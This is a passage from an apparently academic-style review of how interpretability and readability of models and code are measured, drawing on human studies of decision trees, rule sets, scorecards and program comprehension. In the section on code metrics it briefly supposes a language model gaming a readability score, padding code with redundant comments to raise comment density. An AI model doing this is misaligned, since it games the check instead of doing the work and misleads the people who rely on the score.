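Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and *n*ₒ is the number of operations. *n*ₙₐₒ counts the operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and powers, and *n*ₙₐₒ꜀ counts how often one of these acts directly on another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the expression is a cosine.

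On held-out data, the score explained about 55% of the variation between 73 groups of similar formulas. An automatic search guided by the score found formulas at least as accurate as those from a search that only minimised length, at comparable trade-offs between accuracy and readability. But the survey's formulas had at most 31 symbols, so the linear penalty for length may be wrong for longer ones, where a reader starts to lose track. The weights also don't apply directly to if-then rules, which need their own survey.

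*NRevisit* (2025) measures complexity for each reader, using an eye tracker to record how often a programmer's gaze returns to each region of the code. Scores based on these returns correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort measured by electrodes on the scalp. This method avoids assuming a typical programmer, but it can't score code until somebody has read it, and high effort doesn't guarantee that the reader understood the code.

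Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability without human readers, using running time and memory as proxies. These proxies work only because they first rewrite every model as plain Python. When they left models in their original form, where a single library call can hide all the arithmetic, models of the same type got nearly the same scores whatever their size. They applied the method to roughly 40,000 small models, far more than any group could test on people. Trees scored as more readable than neural networks on running time, in line with earlier studies of users, but a neural network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters on memory.

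These stand-ins ignore how readable names are, since a computer runs `x17` as fast as `savings`. Writing out every step also removes some of what helps a person read a program. A loop that repeats one line a hundred times is easy to read, but it becomes a hundred lines when unrolled. Kohler and colleagues note that if the number of repetitions depends on the input, the measured size changes from one decision to the next.

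### Tangled parts

Most of these measures add up values across a program. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, argues that the dependencies between parts matter instead. Weng had a coding agent write and repeatedly revise game-playing programs, and proposes the term "coupling complexity" for the number of interdependent states, rules, tests and past constraints that whoever makes a change must consider at once. An 80-line program in which every line affects every other may be a "time bomb", while 500 lines with clean divisions and good tests may be easy to maintain.

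Anyone who changes one line of the tangled 80-line program must consider the other 79. If the 500-line program is divided into 25 separate modules of 20 lines each, changing a line involves the other 19 in its module, plus whatever that module shares with the rest. The modular program is about six times as long, but each change requires considering only about a quarter as many lines.

Weng adds that tests and recorded replays reduce the burden further, because whoever makes a change can run them instead of working out every consequence in their head. This argument is about maintenance by coding agents and applies only partly to human inspection, since good tests help a person change a program safely without helping them understand it. Weng gives no formula for coupling and reports no experiment that measures it. DepDegree measures one part of coupling, the dependencies between values, but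 not the influence of tests or past decisions.

### Limits and warnings

A measure can serve as a limit if exceeding it makes some kind of reading impractical for everyone. Tree depth meets this test because it caps the number of conditions checked for any single decision. Total conditions, leaves and lines meet it when someone must read the whole tree, rule set or program. Limiting overlap between rules is also useful, because if no case can satisfy two rules that give different answers, readers don't need to learn how the model breaks ties.

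Such limits need to count everything the model uses. In Poesia and Sampaio's chess model, for example, a cap on tree depth would miss the functions that the tree's tests call, which make up nearly all of the model's text. A model within every limit may still be unreadable, as the renamed loan program is. Description length works as a limit only when models are written in one agreed language that their readers know. Running time and memory are better suited to sorting thousands of candidate models before people look at a few.

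Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and the maintainability index are useful only as warnings that a piece of code deserves a second look. SonarSource's tool by default flags any method with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. A plain list of ten `if` rules scores 11, so the tool flags it. Splitting the list into two functions of five rules each lowers the score to 6 per function, but the reader still has the same ten rules to read.

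This weakness matters more when code is generated automatically, because a language model can produce code to suit a score. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, adjust a model's internal activity to push it towards more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity, but they acknowledge that no widely used quantitative measure of readability exists. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared human code with code from five language models on 2,735 Python tasks. The overall readability scores were similar, but the models' code had characteristic faults, including needless complexity and redundant comments. A model rewarded for the density of its comments could therefore raise its score by adding redundant ones.

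Even for measures that work as limits, the right limit has to be found by watching people use models of different sizes, as Piltaver did with decision trees.

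## How large a tree or rule set can people follow?

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave people decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, fish and insects. The smallest tree had 3 leaves and the largest 11, and the tests concerned familiar facts, such as whether an animal has a backbone. The 69 participants were data-mining researchers, other computer specialists and students, and 52 of them completed the whole survey. Four tasks measured how well they could use the trees:

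| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Follow the tree to find an animal's class | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Pick the features that must change for the animal to land in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check a statement about a class against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find what is unusual about a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

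Classifying an animal is simulation in Lipton's sense, and almost everyone could do it. The discovery task used trees that put most members of a class in one leaf and a few exceptions in another, such as flying and flightless birds. The task is a small version of the auditor's search for a rarely used leaf. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although no tree had more than 11 leaves. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%, so some of the difficulty probably came from lack of practice.

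### Depth for one decision, leaves for the whole tree

Answering time depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read. When Piltaver and colleagues moved the relevant leaf deeper in the classification task but kept the number of leaves and branches fixed, answering time rose significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves slowed people less, and only on nontrivial questions. They mattered more for validation and discovery, which require reading more than one path.

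Participants also rated how comprehensible 11 of the trees were as a whole. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. This fits the idea that depth matters more for local inspection and the number of leaves for global inspection.

The way a tree looks on the page also made a large difference. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible than the other. On average, people rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points more comprehensible than one with 10, a tree with meaningful names 1.54 points more than one with meaningless names, and a coloured diagram 2.31 points more than the same tree in plain text (the format of the income tree earlier). A leaf count captures only the first of these effects. Each comparison rests on a single question, and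 participants had already spent most of the survey using the coloured diagrams, which probably biased them towards that format.

Participants also took longer and made more mistakes when checking a negated statement against a tree than when checking a positive one. Negation had a larger effect than any change in the tree's depth, number of leaves or branching.

### Tables, trees and rules

Researchers had earlier compared different forms of model. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, worked with business students who had never used any of the formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. As Piltaver and colleagues summarise the results, they favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. The toy income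 classifier looks like this as such a table:

| Hours a week | Degree | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | any | any | low |
| 40 or more | yes | under 30 | low |
| 40 or more | yes | 30 or over | high |
| 40 to 49 | no | any | low |
| 50 or more | no | under 40 | low |
| 50 or more | no | 40 or over | high |

A reader can stop at the first row that fits, because no other row can apply. Each feature also has its own column. But a table can grow quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and if few of the rows can merge, the table will be far longer than a tree or rule set that makes the same decisions. An advantage found with small tables may therefore not hold for large ones.

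Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The students found the trees more understandable than the rules, but they gave only opinions. Piltaver and colleagues added timed tasks and larger trees, partly to improve on that design.

### Rules about aliens

The most careful experiments on rule sets came from a group at Harvard and Google. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Both studies used decision sets, which an earlier study had found easier than rule lists.

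The rules described the tastes or illnesses of invented aliens, so people couldn't guess the answers from experience, as they can with rules about loans or human patients. Each question introduced a different alien so that people couldn't carry over what they had learned. Half of the experiments concerned meals and half concerned medicines, to see whether the higher stakes of medicine changed the results. A list on the screen showed what belonged to each category, for example that bagels, rice and pasta are grains.

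Lage and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each rule set:

- **Simulation:** given these facts about the alien, what should it eat?
- **Verification:** would this particular meal satisfy it?
- **Counterfactual:** if one of the facts were different, would the answer change?

They wrote the rule sets by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. Some sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Others had 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. A third group repeated the relevant conditions between 2 and 5 times. Narayanan and colleagues had used similar variations but asked only verification questions. The two studies give these estimates of the extra seconds a person needed:

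| Change to the rule set | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each answer | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the 2019 experiments, going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added roughly 10. Repeated conditions added a few seconds at most, too little to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues concluded that designers should worry most about new concepts, then about length, and least about repetition. Algorithms for learning decision sets had focused on reducing overlap between rules, which is close to repetition, the factor that mattered least.

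The order of the top two factors, concepts and length, is less certain than this suggests. In the 2018 estimates, eight more lines added 26 to 30 seconds and four more concepts added 18 to 34, so length mattered about as much as concepts. The design also made concepts time-consuming. According to the longer report on the 2019 experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people had to work through every concept to reach the answer, but could skim past lines that didn't apply. In a rule set where most concepts are irrelevant to most cases, an extra concept might add much less time.

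### Slower, but no less accurate

None of these changes had a detectable effect on accuracy in 2019. Several features of the experiments kept accuracy high, so this result doesn't show that readers can handle any amount of complexity given enough time. The researchers set no time limit and told people to put accuracy before speed. They also dropped anyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took over five minutes on a question. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at following rules.

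With those incentives, harder rule sets mostly slowed people down. When the researchers imposed time pressure in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as the time ran out. A doctor with two minutes per patient works in conditions closer to those of the pilot studies than to those of the main experiment. Even without a time limit, Narayanan and colleagues saw accuracy decline slightly as rule sets got longer. Accuracy rose slightly with more concepts, which they suggest is because some kinds of difficulty push people into slower, more careful thinking.

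The type of question affected accuracy much more than the size of the rule set did. In the 2019 experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were about 76% lower for medicines and 82% lower for meals. A person must answer a counterfactual question to check whether an applicant of another sex would have received the same decision. Testing only whether people can work out a model's output may therefore overstate how well they can check it for bias.

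### Naming a concept slowed readers down

A rule set can either give a concept a name or write its conditions out wherever they are needed. This example adapts one that Narayanan and colleagues showed to participants:

```
Named:
  checking the news OR coughing   →  windy
  weekend AND windy               →  fruit AND grains

Written out:
  weekend AND (checking the news OR coughing)  →  fruit AND grains
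```

Names slowed people by 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 study and by 8 to 13 seconds in the 2019 study, with no clear gain in accuracy. Both groups of researchers had expected names to help, since a name lets the reader remember one thing instead of several.

One likely reason is that readers have to look at a second line to understand a named concept. In the example, someone who knows that the alien is coughing must find the definition of "windy", remember it and then look for the rule that uses it. The written-out version puts everything in one place. The names were also arbitrary, and each concept appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

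Programmers name functions because they expect to use them many times. A concept that takes ten seconds to learn and saves two seconds per use makes up the learning time after five uses, but the concepts in the alien experiments were not used often enough to do so. Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether the result persists with familiar concepts and more frequent use, and they cite an earlier experiment in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made readers faster. The alien experiments are therefore good evidence against naming a concept that the rules use once or twice, but weak evidence about names in a large system.

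### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

People can follow every step of a model and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models were linear formulas, so the results apply only indirectly to rules and trees.

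One formula used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Some people saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The two formulas gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment in the experiments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Having to multiply and add eight numbers apparently made the formula a hindrance.

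Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who had seen a formula corrected this price less than people who had seen only the prediction. The two-feature formula did not help people correct the price, although they could simulate it well.

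Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, people saw the model from the start again, and the disadvantage returned, except among those who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results support the idea that the formula had distracted people.

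These results are evidence against giving people a readable model and expecting them to catch its errors as they use it. They are much weaker evidence against inspecting the model before anyone uses it. The researchers knew which apartment the model would misprice because they had read the formula and noticed that bathrooms added a lot to the predicted price. They were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. The participants were also laypeople, and a surveyor might have noticed the extra bathrooms with or without the formula.

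### When people prefer the longer model

In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the common assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable. They focus on plausibility, roughly whether a person would accept a rule as an explanation, and report that people weakly preferred longer rules in some domains.

The income classifier suggests why this might happen. "People with a degree have high incomes" is easy to follow, but a reader can quickly think of exceptions, such as recent graduates and part-time workers. "People with a degree who are 30 or over and work at least 40 hours a week have high incomes" deals with both exceptions. It takes longer to read, but it sounds more like something an expert would say.

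Lage and colleagues cite a small qualitative study of a recommendation system in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how it worked. They also cite Allahyari and Lavesson's survey as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand. The link the survey found between model size and people's opinions was evidently too weak to settle the question. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage involved people in the search for a model and found signs that different measures of simplicity suited different datasets.

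Most of this evidence is compatible with the timing experiments, because people were answering a different question. A longer rule can seem more convincing and still take longer to apply. Being convincing isn't always an advantage when people need to inspect a rule, since a plausible rule that is wrong may be the hardest kind to catch. Lage and colleagues mention a study of medical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased doctors' trust but also led them to rely on the system too much.

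The evidence shows that making a model as small as possible is a poor goal in itself. If a rule omits a condition that readers know is important, they may read it quickly but still be unsure what the model is doing.

### How many rules factory staff would inspect

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, asked people at REHAU, a German manufacturer of plastic products, what they would want from a rule-based assistant. The assistant would recommend settings for machines such as an extruder, which melts plastic and presses it into shape. After a pilot interview, the researchers interviewed four members of staff, who answered for several jobs:

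| Job | Rules they would accept |
|---|---|
| Machine operator | Any number in total, but at most about 4 that apply to the current situation |
| Process engineer | 15 to 20 in total for the extruder |
| Data scientist | No fixed limit, but 30 to 100 would make a highly complex model |

The answers differ because the jobs require different kinds of inspection. An operator wants to know why the assistant recommends a setting now, so only the matching rules matter. A process engineer also wants to learn from the whole model how to improve the machinery, so it must be small. The data scientists were willing to examine some of the rules closely and trust the rest if those performed equally well in tests. They also minded overlap between rules more than one would expect from the alien experiments, and said they would accept more rules if these were clearly different from one another.

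A rule for the extruder could be much longer than one about an alien's lunch. Each rule could specify a range for each of the extruder's eight adjustable settings and then predict the pressure with a linear formula, so twenty rules could contain 160 ranges and 20 formulas.

These numbers are opinions about a system that nobody had yet built. None of the four people was working as an operator, though two had started out in that job. Heider and colleagues warn that the answers may not apply to other factories, and they did not test whether anyone could find a fault in 20 rules. The interviews are still useful because the people interviewed would have to work with the model, and even the specialists regarded a hundred rules as a lot.

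### From ten rules to hundreds

The largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues tested had 11 leaves, and none had more than 20 nodes. The largest rule set in the alien experiments had ten rules, and the largest house-price formula had eight features. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of their trees to keep the text legible. They said people rarely use large trees in practice and advised caution in applying their results to them. Kumar and colleagues' method produced a classifier with 74 rules, about seven times as many as the largest alien rule set. A tree with 5,000 nodes is 250 times as large as the largest tree Piltaver and colleagues tested.

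In their survey, Piltaver and colleagues asked questions that required reading up to seven levels down a tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has ten levels, so tracing a single decision through it takes only three more tests than people managed in the survey. The whole tree would fill some 40 pages, but a computer could display just the path the reader needs.

Large rule sets are harder to follow than large trees, because a reader may have to scan all the rules to find those that apply. If each rule adds the same amount of time as in the alien experiments, answering one question about 300 rules would take between 5 and 19 minutes. This assumes that the three-hundredth rule adds no more time than the tenth, which these studies did not test. It could add less if the reader can search the text for a word, or far more if the reader has to compare rules with one another, since ten rules form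 45 pairs and 300 rules form 44,850.

Questions about the whole model require the most extrapolation. The best evidence is the discovery task, in which students got more than a third of the answers wrong on trees with at most 11 leaves. It would be surprising if they did better on a tree with a thousand leaves, but that is an inference from small models. So is any claim that people stop understanding a rule set at a particular size, such as 50 or 100 rules.

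Practice might move that point. Participants in the alien experiments were given a new set of rules with every question and finished in about 20 minutes. An engineer who maintained the same 300 rules for a year would know where to look and which rules caused trouble, but none of these experiments followed anyone for that long.

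## Are ordered or unordered rules easier to understand?

The alien experiments used decision sets because Lakkaraju and colleagues had found them easier to understand than rule lists. Unlike the rules in a decision set, those in a rule list are joined by "else", so each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does.

### Four rules in order

This list predicts whether a flight will leave late. It adapts an example from Yang and van Leeuwen's *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024).

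```
1  IF       snow                                     THEN late
2  ELSE IF  departs before 9                         THEN on time
3  ELSE IF  plane arrived late AND short turnaround  THEN late
4  ELSE IF  large hub AND holiday week               THEN late
   ELSE     on time
```

With the hidden conditions written out, it becomes:

```
1  snow                                              → late
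2  NOT snow AND before 9                             → on time
3  NOT snow AND NOT before 9
     AND plane arrived late AND short turnaround     → late
4  NOT snow AND NOT before 9
     AND NOT (plane arrived late AND short turnaround)
     AND large hub AND holiday week                  → late
   none of the above                                 → on time
```

The fourth rule has gained three negations, and the tenth rule of a longer list would gain nine. A rule with two conditions fails if either one is false. If every rule has two conditions of its own, the first nine can therefore fail in 2⁹ = 512 different ways, and the tenth rule covers all of them.

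Readers can sometimes skip an earlier rule that makes the same prediction. Rules 1, 3 and 4 all predict a late flight, so anyone who only wants the prediction can apply rules 3 and 4 without checking for snow. They still have to check rule 2, which predicts the opposite. This shortcut doesn't work if each rule gives its own probability of a delay, because then no two rules give the same answer.

Rivest, who called these lists decision lists, suggested reading them as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions first. Rivest wanted a form that computers could learn efficiently from examples, but many human rules also work this way:

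```
IF       banned             THEN refuse
ELSE IF  has a ticket       THEN admit
ELSE IF  on the guest list  THEN admit
ELSE     refuse
```

Each rule in the ordered list has one condition. Unordered rules for admission need two each, because both must add "not banned". With ten grounds for a ban and ten for admission, the list would have 20 conditions, but unordered rules for admission would need ten rules of eleven conditions each. Unordered rules for refusal would be shorter, though one of them would consist of ten negations. Rivest proved that, for any limit on conditions per rule, some ordered lists can't be rewritten as unordered rules within that limit, whether the rules are for "yes" or for "no". In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) corrected a false step in the proof.

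### The same rules without an order

Deleting every "else" from the flight list turns it into a decision set of four rules and a default. A reader can understand each rule on its own, unless two rules that match the same flight give different predictions. For example, a 7 a.m. flight in snow matches rule 1, which predicts a delay, and rule 2, which predicts an on-time departure.

Lakkaraju and colleagues break such ties in favour of the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data:

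$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The precision *P* is the share of the rule's matches that it gets right. The recall *R* is the share of all cases with that outcome that the rule matches. Suppose the training data hold 1,000 flights, of which 400 left late:

| Rule | Matches | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow → late | 100 | 90 | 90% | 22.5% | 0.36 |
| Before 9 → on time | 300 | 240 | 80% | 40% | 0.53 |

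The morning rule takes precedence over the snow rule, so the decision set predicts an on-time departure where the list predicted a delay. The snow rule is right more often, but it ranks lower because it covers few of the late flights. In effect it now means "snow AND NOT before 9", and a reader can't tell this from the printed rules.

Yang and van Leeuwen argue that tie-breaking of this kind brings the order back in a form harder to trace than a list, since a list shows which rule comes first. Their own method pools the training cases that match any of the competing rules. In their example, snow in winter gives a 72% chance of delay and an evening departure from a large hub gives 35%. If the first rule matched 100 training flights, the second matched 300 others and no flight matched both, a snowy evening flight from a hub gets (72 + 105) / 400, or 44%. This is lower than the figure for snow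 alone, though most travellers would expect snow and a busy hub together to be worse. The method discourages such cases by penalising overlap between rules that give very different probabilities. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, left a user study of whether experts find such rules easier to understand for future work.

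A simpler remedy is to let every rule give the same answer, as Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017) do in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*. The flight list then becomes:

```
IF  snow                                              THEN late
IF  9 or later AND plane arrived late
      AND short turnaround                            THEN late
IF  9 or later AND large hub AND holiday week         THEN late
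Default: on time
```

This set makes the same decisions as the original list, and its rules can't conflict. But it has no rule for flights that leave on time. To explain why the model predicts that a flight will leave on time, a reader must show that none of the three rules applies, which again requires negations.

### Learning sets with little overlap

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to keep conflicts rare by making overlap part of what their algorithm minimises. Leaving out constants that don't affect which decision set *R* is best, the algorithm looks for the set that maximises

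$$-\lambda_1 |R| - \lambda_2 L - \lambda_3 O_{\text{same}} - \lambda_4 O_{\text{diff}} + \lambda_5 C - \lambda_6 W + \lambda_7 K$$

|*R*| is the number of rules and *L* is the total number of conditions. The two *O* terms count training cases that pairs of rules share, separately for pairs that give the same answer and pairs that give different ones. *C* is the number of classes with at least one rule, *W* counts the cases that rules cover wrongly, and *K* counts the cases that at least one rule covers correctly. The λs set how much each term matters.

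Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm searches for a good one. On medical records covering six diseases, it produced 12 rules with about three conditions each. When the researchers removed the two overlap terms, average overlap between pairs of rules rose from 9% to 16%, and predictive performance hardly changed. Removing the brevity terms more than doubled the length of the rules and raised performance modestly, from 61.2 to 63.6, where guessing scores 50.

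The overlap terms count only cases in the training data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that two rules may therefore still conflict on a new case, although a solver can search for such conflicts in advance.

### The test on students

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the two forms by testing 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a rule list that an algorithm had learned from the medical records. In ten true-or-false questions, the students read a few facts about a patient and judged whether these were enough to be sure of a particular disease. In two more, they described in writing the patients whom the model would diagnose with a disease.

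| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions correct | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The gap in the descriptions is very large. Students who saw the list often left out the negations from earlier rules, or described one disease as what remains after ruling out another. But if the groups were about equal in size, only about eight descriptions of the list were correct, so the averages for time and length are rough.

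The study shows that people overlook the hidden conditions in a list. It is weaker evidence that decision sets are generally easier to understand, because the set and the list came from different algorithms and contained different rules. The list also had no rule for two of the six diseases. The guidelines for marking students' descriptions covered the rules and their logical structure but not the tie-breaking function, so students with the decision set could apparently ignore its hidden order without losing marks.

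Participants never had to predict the outcome for a patient whose details were all known. Lists should do best at this task, because a reader who works down from the top has already ruled out the earlier rules by the time they reach the one that applies. Lage and colleagues later asked about complete cases, but only with decision sets, so neither experiment shows whether lists or sets are better for this task.

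The way researchers count conditions also affects the comparison. Lakkaraju and colleagues print a small ordered list with 10 conditions in six rules and a small unordered set with 18 in seven. But they count the length of a rule in a list as its own conditions plus those of every rule above it, so the list's rules average 6.7 conditions and the set's average 2.6. This is a fair measure of the work of understanding one rule in isolation, but it overstates the work of reading the whole list once from top to bottom, because it counts the early rules repeatedly.

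### Rules that vote

A scoring system can use the same rules as a rule list. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes the two as differing in the last step. In both, each rule that applies supplies a number, but a scoring system adds the numbers while a rule list keeps only the first.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives a scorecard for spotting people who may default on a credit card. High use of available credit adds 5 points, a short time in employment adds 3, and low age adds 1. The lender flags anyone with 6 points or more, so it would flag an applicant with only high credit use and a short time in employment, who scores 8.

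Each line is easy to read, but short employment and low age are interchangeable, which a reader might not realize because short employment has three times as many points. Either one brings an applicant with high credit use to the threshold, since 5 + 3 = 8 and 5 + 1 = 6, and without high credit use the two together reach only 4. The scorecard is therefore equivalent to "high credit use AND (short employment OR low age)". If the lender raised the threshold to 7, age would never affect a decision, though its line on the card would look the same.

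A reader can check every combination of three conditions. With 20 conditions worth one point each and a threshold of 10, 184,756 different groups of ten exactly reach the threshold. "At least 10 of these 20" is still easy to understand, and much shorter than any equivalent decision set. But if the 20 conditions all have different weights, there may be no such summary.

Some voting models require the reader to consider every rule for every case. *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes a medical model with ten rules, each of which gives one probability if the patient meets its condition and another if not. The prediction is the average of the ten probabilities. If a rule gives 80% when met and 30% otherwise, meeting it raises the prediction by only 5 percentage points, so no single rule explains much of the prediction.

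Experiments haven't settled whether people understand weights or rules better. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict an AI model's outputs using a decision tree, a set of weights or both. Weights helped most with a model that rated wine, where the features had roughly additive effects, while the tree helped most with a model that classified mushrooms, where they didn't. People found the tree harder to apply from memory than with it in front of them, but no such difference appeared with weights. The weights applied to six features rather than to rules, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rules that vote. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed several simplified forms of a model to finance professionals and AI researchers, and found that the form people preferred depended on their profession.

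### Putting conditions in columns

Layout can make a large difference even when the rules stay the same. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested this on 338 people in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*. They used 18 unordered rules, nearly twice as many as in the largest alien rule set. The rules predicted disease risk from eight features, which the researchers renamed after minerals so that people couldn't guess the answers.

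One group saw the rules as ordinary text. The others saw them in a table with one column per feature, so that all the conditions on calcium, for example, lined up vertically. Some questions gave a feature's value and asked for the most common prediction among the matching rules. The table cut the average time to answer these by about 19 seconds, from just over 40 seconds. Other questions gave a prediction and asked which value of a feature was most common among the rules for it. The table cut the time for these by 7 seconds, or by 11 if it used coloured marks instead of letters for low, medium and high. Accuracy barely changed.

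These questions required people to compare and count rules, which columns make easy. They didn't require people to apply a tie-breaking function, and the study didn't include rule lists. Earlier experiments suggest that the best layout depends on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a longer paper on the same work, cites a 1986 study in which people did better with structured if-then-else text than with trees or tables when they had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. In the study by Huysmans and colleagues, people did best with tables.

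### One decision, one class or the whole model

The best form depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Rule list | Decision set | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model decide here? | Read down to the first match | Find all matches and break any tie | Find all matches and add |
| Which cases get this answer? | Combine its rules with the negations of earlier ones | Read its rules and check for conflicts | Find every combination that reaches the threshold |
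| What does the whole model do? | Follow the rules in order | Read every rule and compare those that may overlap | Work out how all the weights combine |

A list probably takes the least work when someone makes a single decision by hand. If the matching rule is equally likely to be anywhere in a list of 100, the reader checks about 50 rules on average, whereas a decision set or scoring system requires checking all 100. Software that displays only the matching rule removes this advantage. With a list, that display can also mislead, because the prediction depends on the earlier rules not matching. In the flight list, rule 3 predicts a delay for a late plane with a short turnaround, but the same flight at 8 a.m. would match rule 2 and be predicted to be on time.

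Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested a simple way for people to complete such reasons, which is to add one failed condition from every earlier rule to the conditions of the matching rule. The result is always correct but can include many unnecessary conditions, about half of them on average in the worst dataset. They also proved that deciding whether any change to a case would alter a list's answer is NP-complete, so someone who wants to know how to get a different answer may need a computer. They expect decision sets to be at least as difficult to explain.

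For a question about one class, such as which patients the model diagnoses with depression, the student experiment favours decision sets, and the advantage should grow with the number of rules. If each rule has two conditions, the last rule in a list of ten depends on 20 conditions, and the last in a list of 100 depends on 200. In a decision set, it still depends on only two. However, a larger decision set has many more pairs of rules that might conflict, and a scoring system with 100 rules could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of matching rules. A decision set avoids most of this problem if its rules all give the same answer, or if a solver has shown that no two of them conflict, and each rule can then be read on its own, wherever it appears.

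## How well do programmers understand code they did not write?

In one respect, ordinary programs are harder to read than rule lists and decision sets. Their values change as they run, so the effect of a line can depend on everything the program did before reaching it. Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, cite an estimate that developers spend 70% of their time understanding code before they can change it.

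### Guessing and tracing

Researchers who study program comprehension describe two ways of reading code. In top-down reading, a programmer guesses what the code is for, usually from its name and general shape, and then looks for lines that confirm the guess. In bottom-up reading, the programmer works out what each line does and combines the lines into larger steps. Experienced programmers mostly guess when the code looks familiar, and trace it line by line when a guess fails.

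This short Python function shows the risk of guessing:

```
def average_overdue(payments, today):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for p in payments:
        if p.due < today:
            total += p.amount
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

The name suggests that it returns the average size of the overdue payments. A running total, a counter, a loop and a division are all there, as a reader would expect. Suppose there are three payments, of which the first two are overdue:

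| Payment | Overdue? | `total` afterwards | `count` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 100 | 1 |
| 200 | yes | 300 | 2 |
| 300 | no | 300 | 3 |

The function returns 300 / 3 = 100, but the average overdue payment is 150. The line `count += 1` is indented one level too little, so it counts every payment. A reader who traces the loop will probably notice this, but one who only checks that the expected parts are present may not.

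Programmers read code quickly by guessing what it does. Those in Peitek's experiment were much slower when scrambled names left them nothing to guess from. But guessing works worst for finding faults, because a faulty program usually looks much like the correct one.

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, limits tracing. Psychologists commonly put its capacity at about four unrelated items. The function above already requires four: the total, the count, the current payment and the place in the loop. A programmer who recognizes a running total can treat several lines as one item, which is a large part of what experience adds. When code has ten changing values and no familiar pattern, readers have to take notes or keep rereading.

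### Misreading a single line

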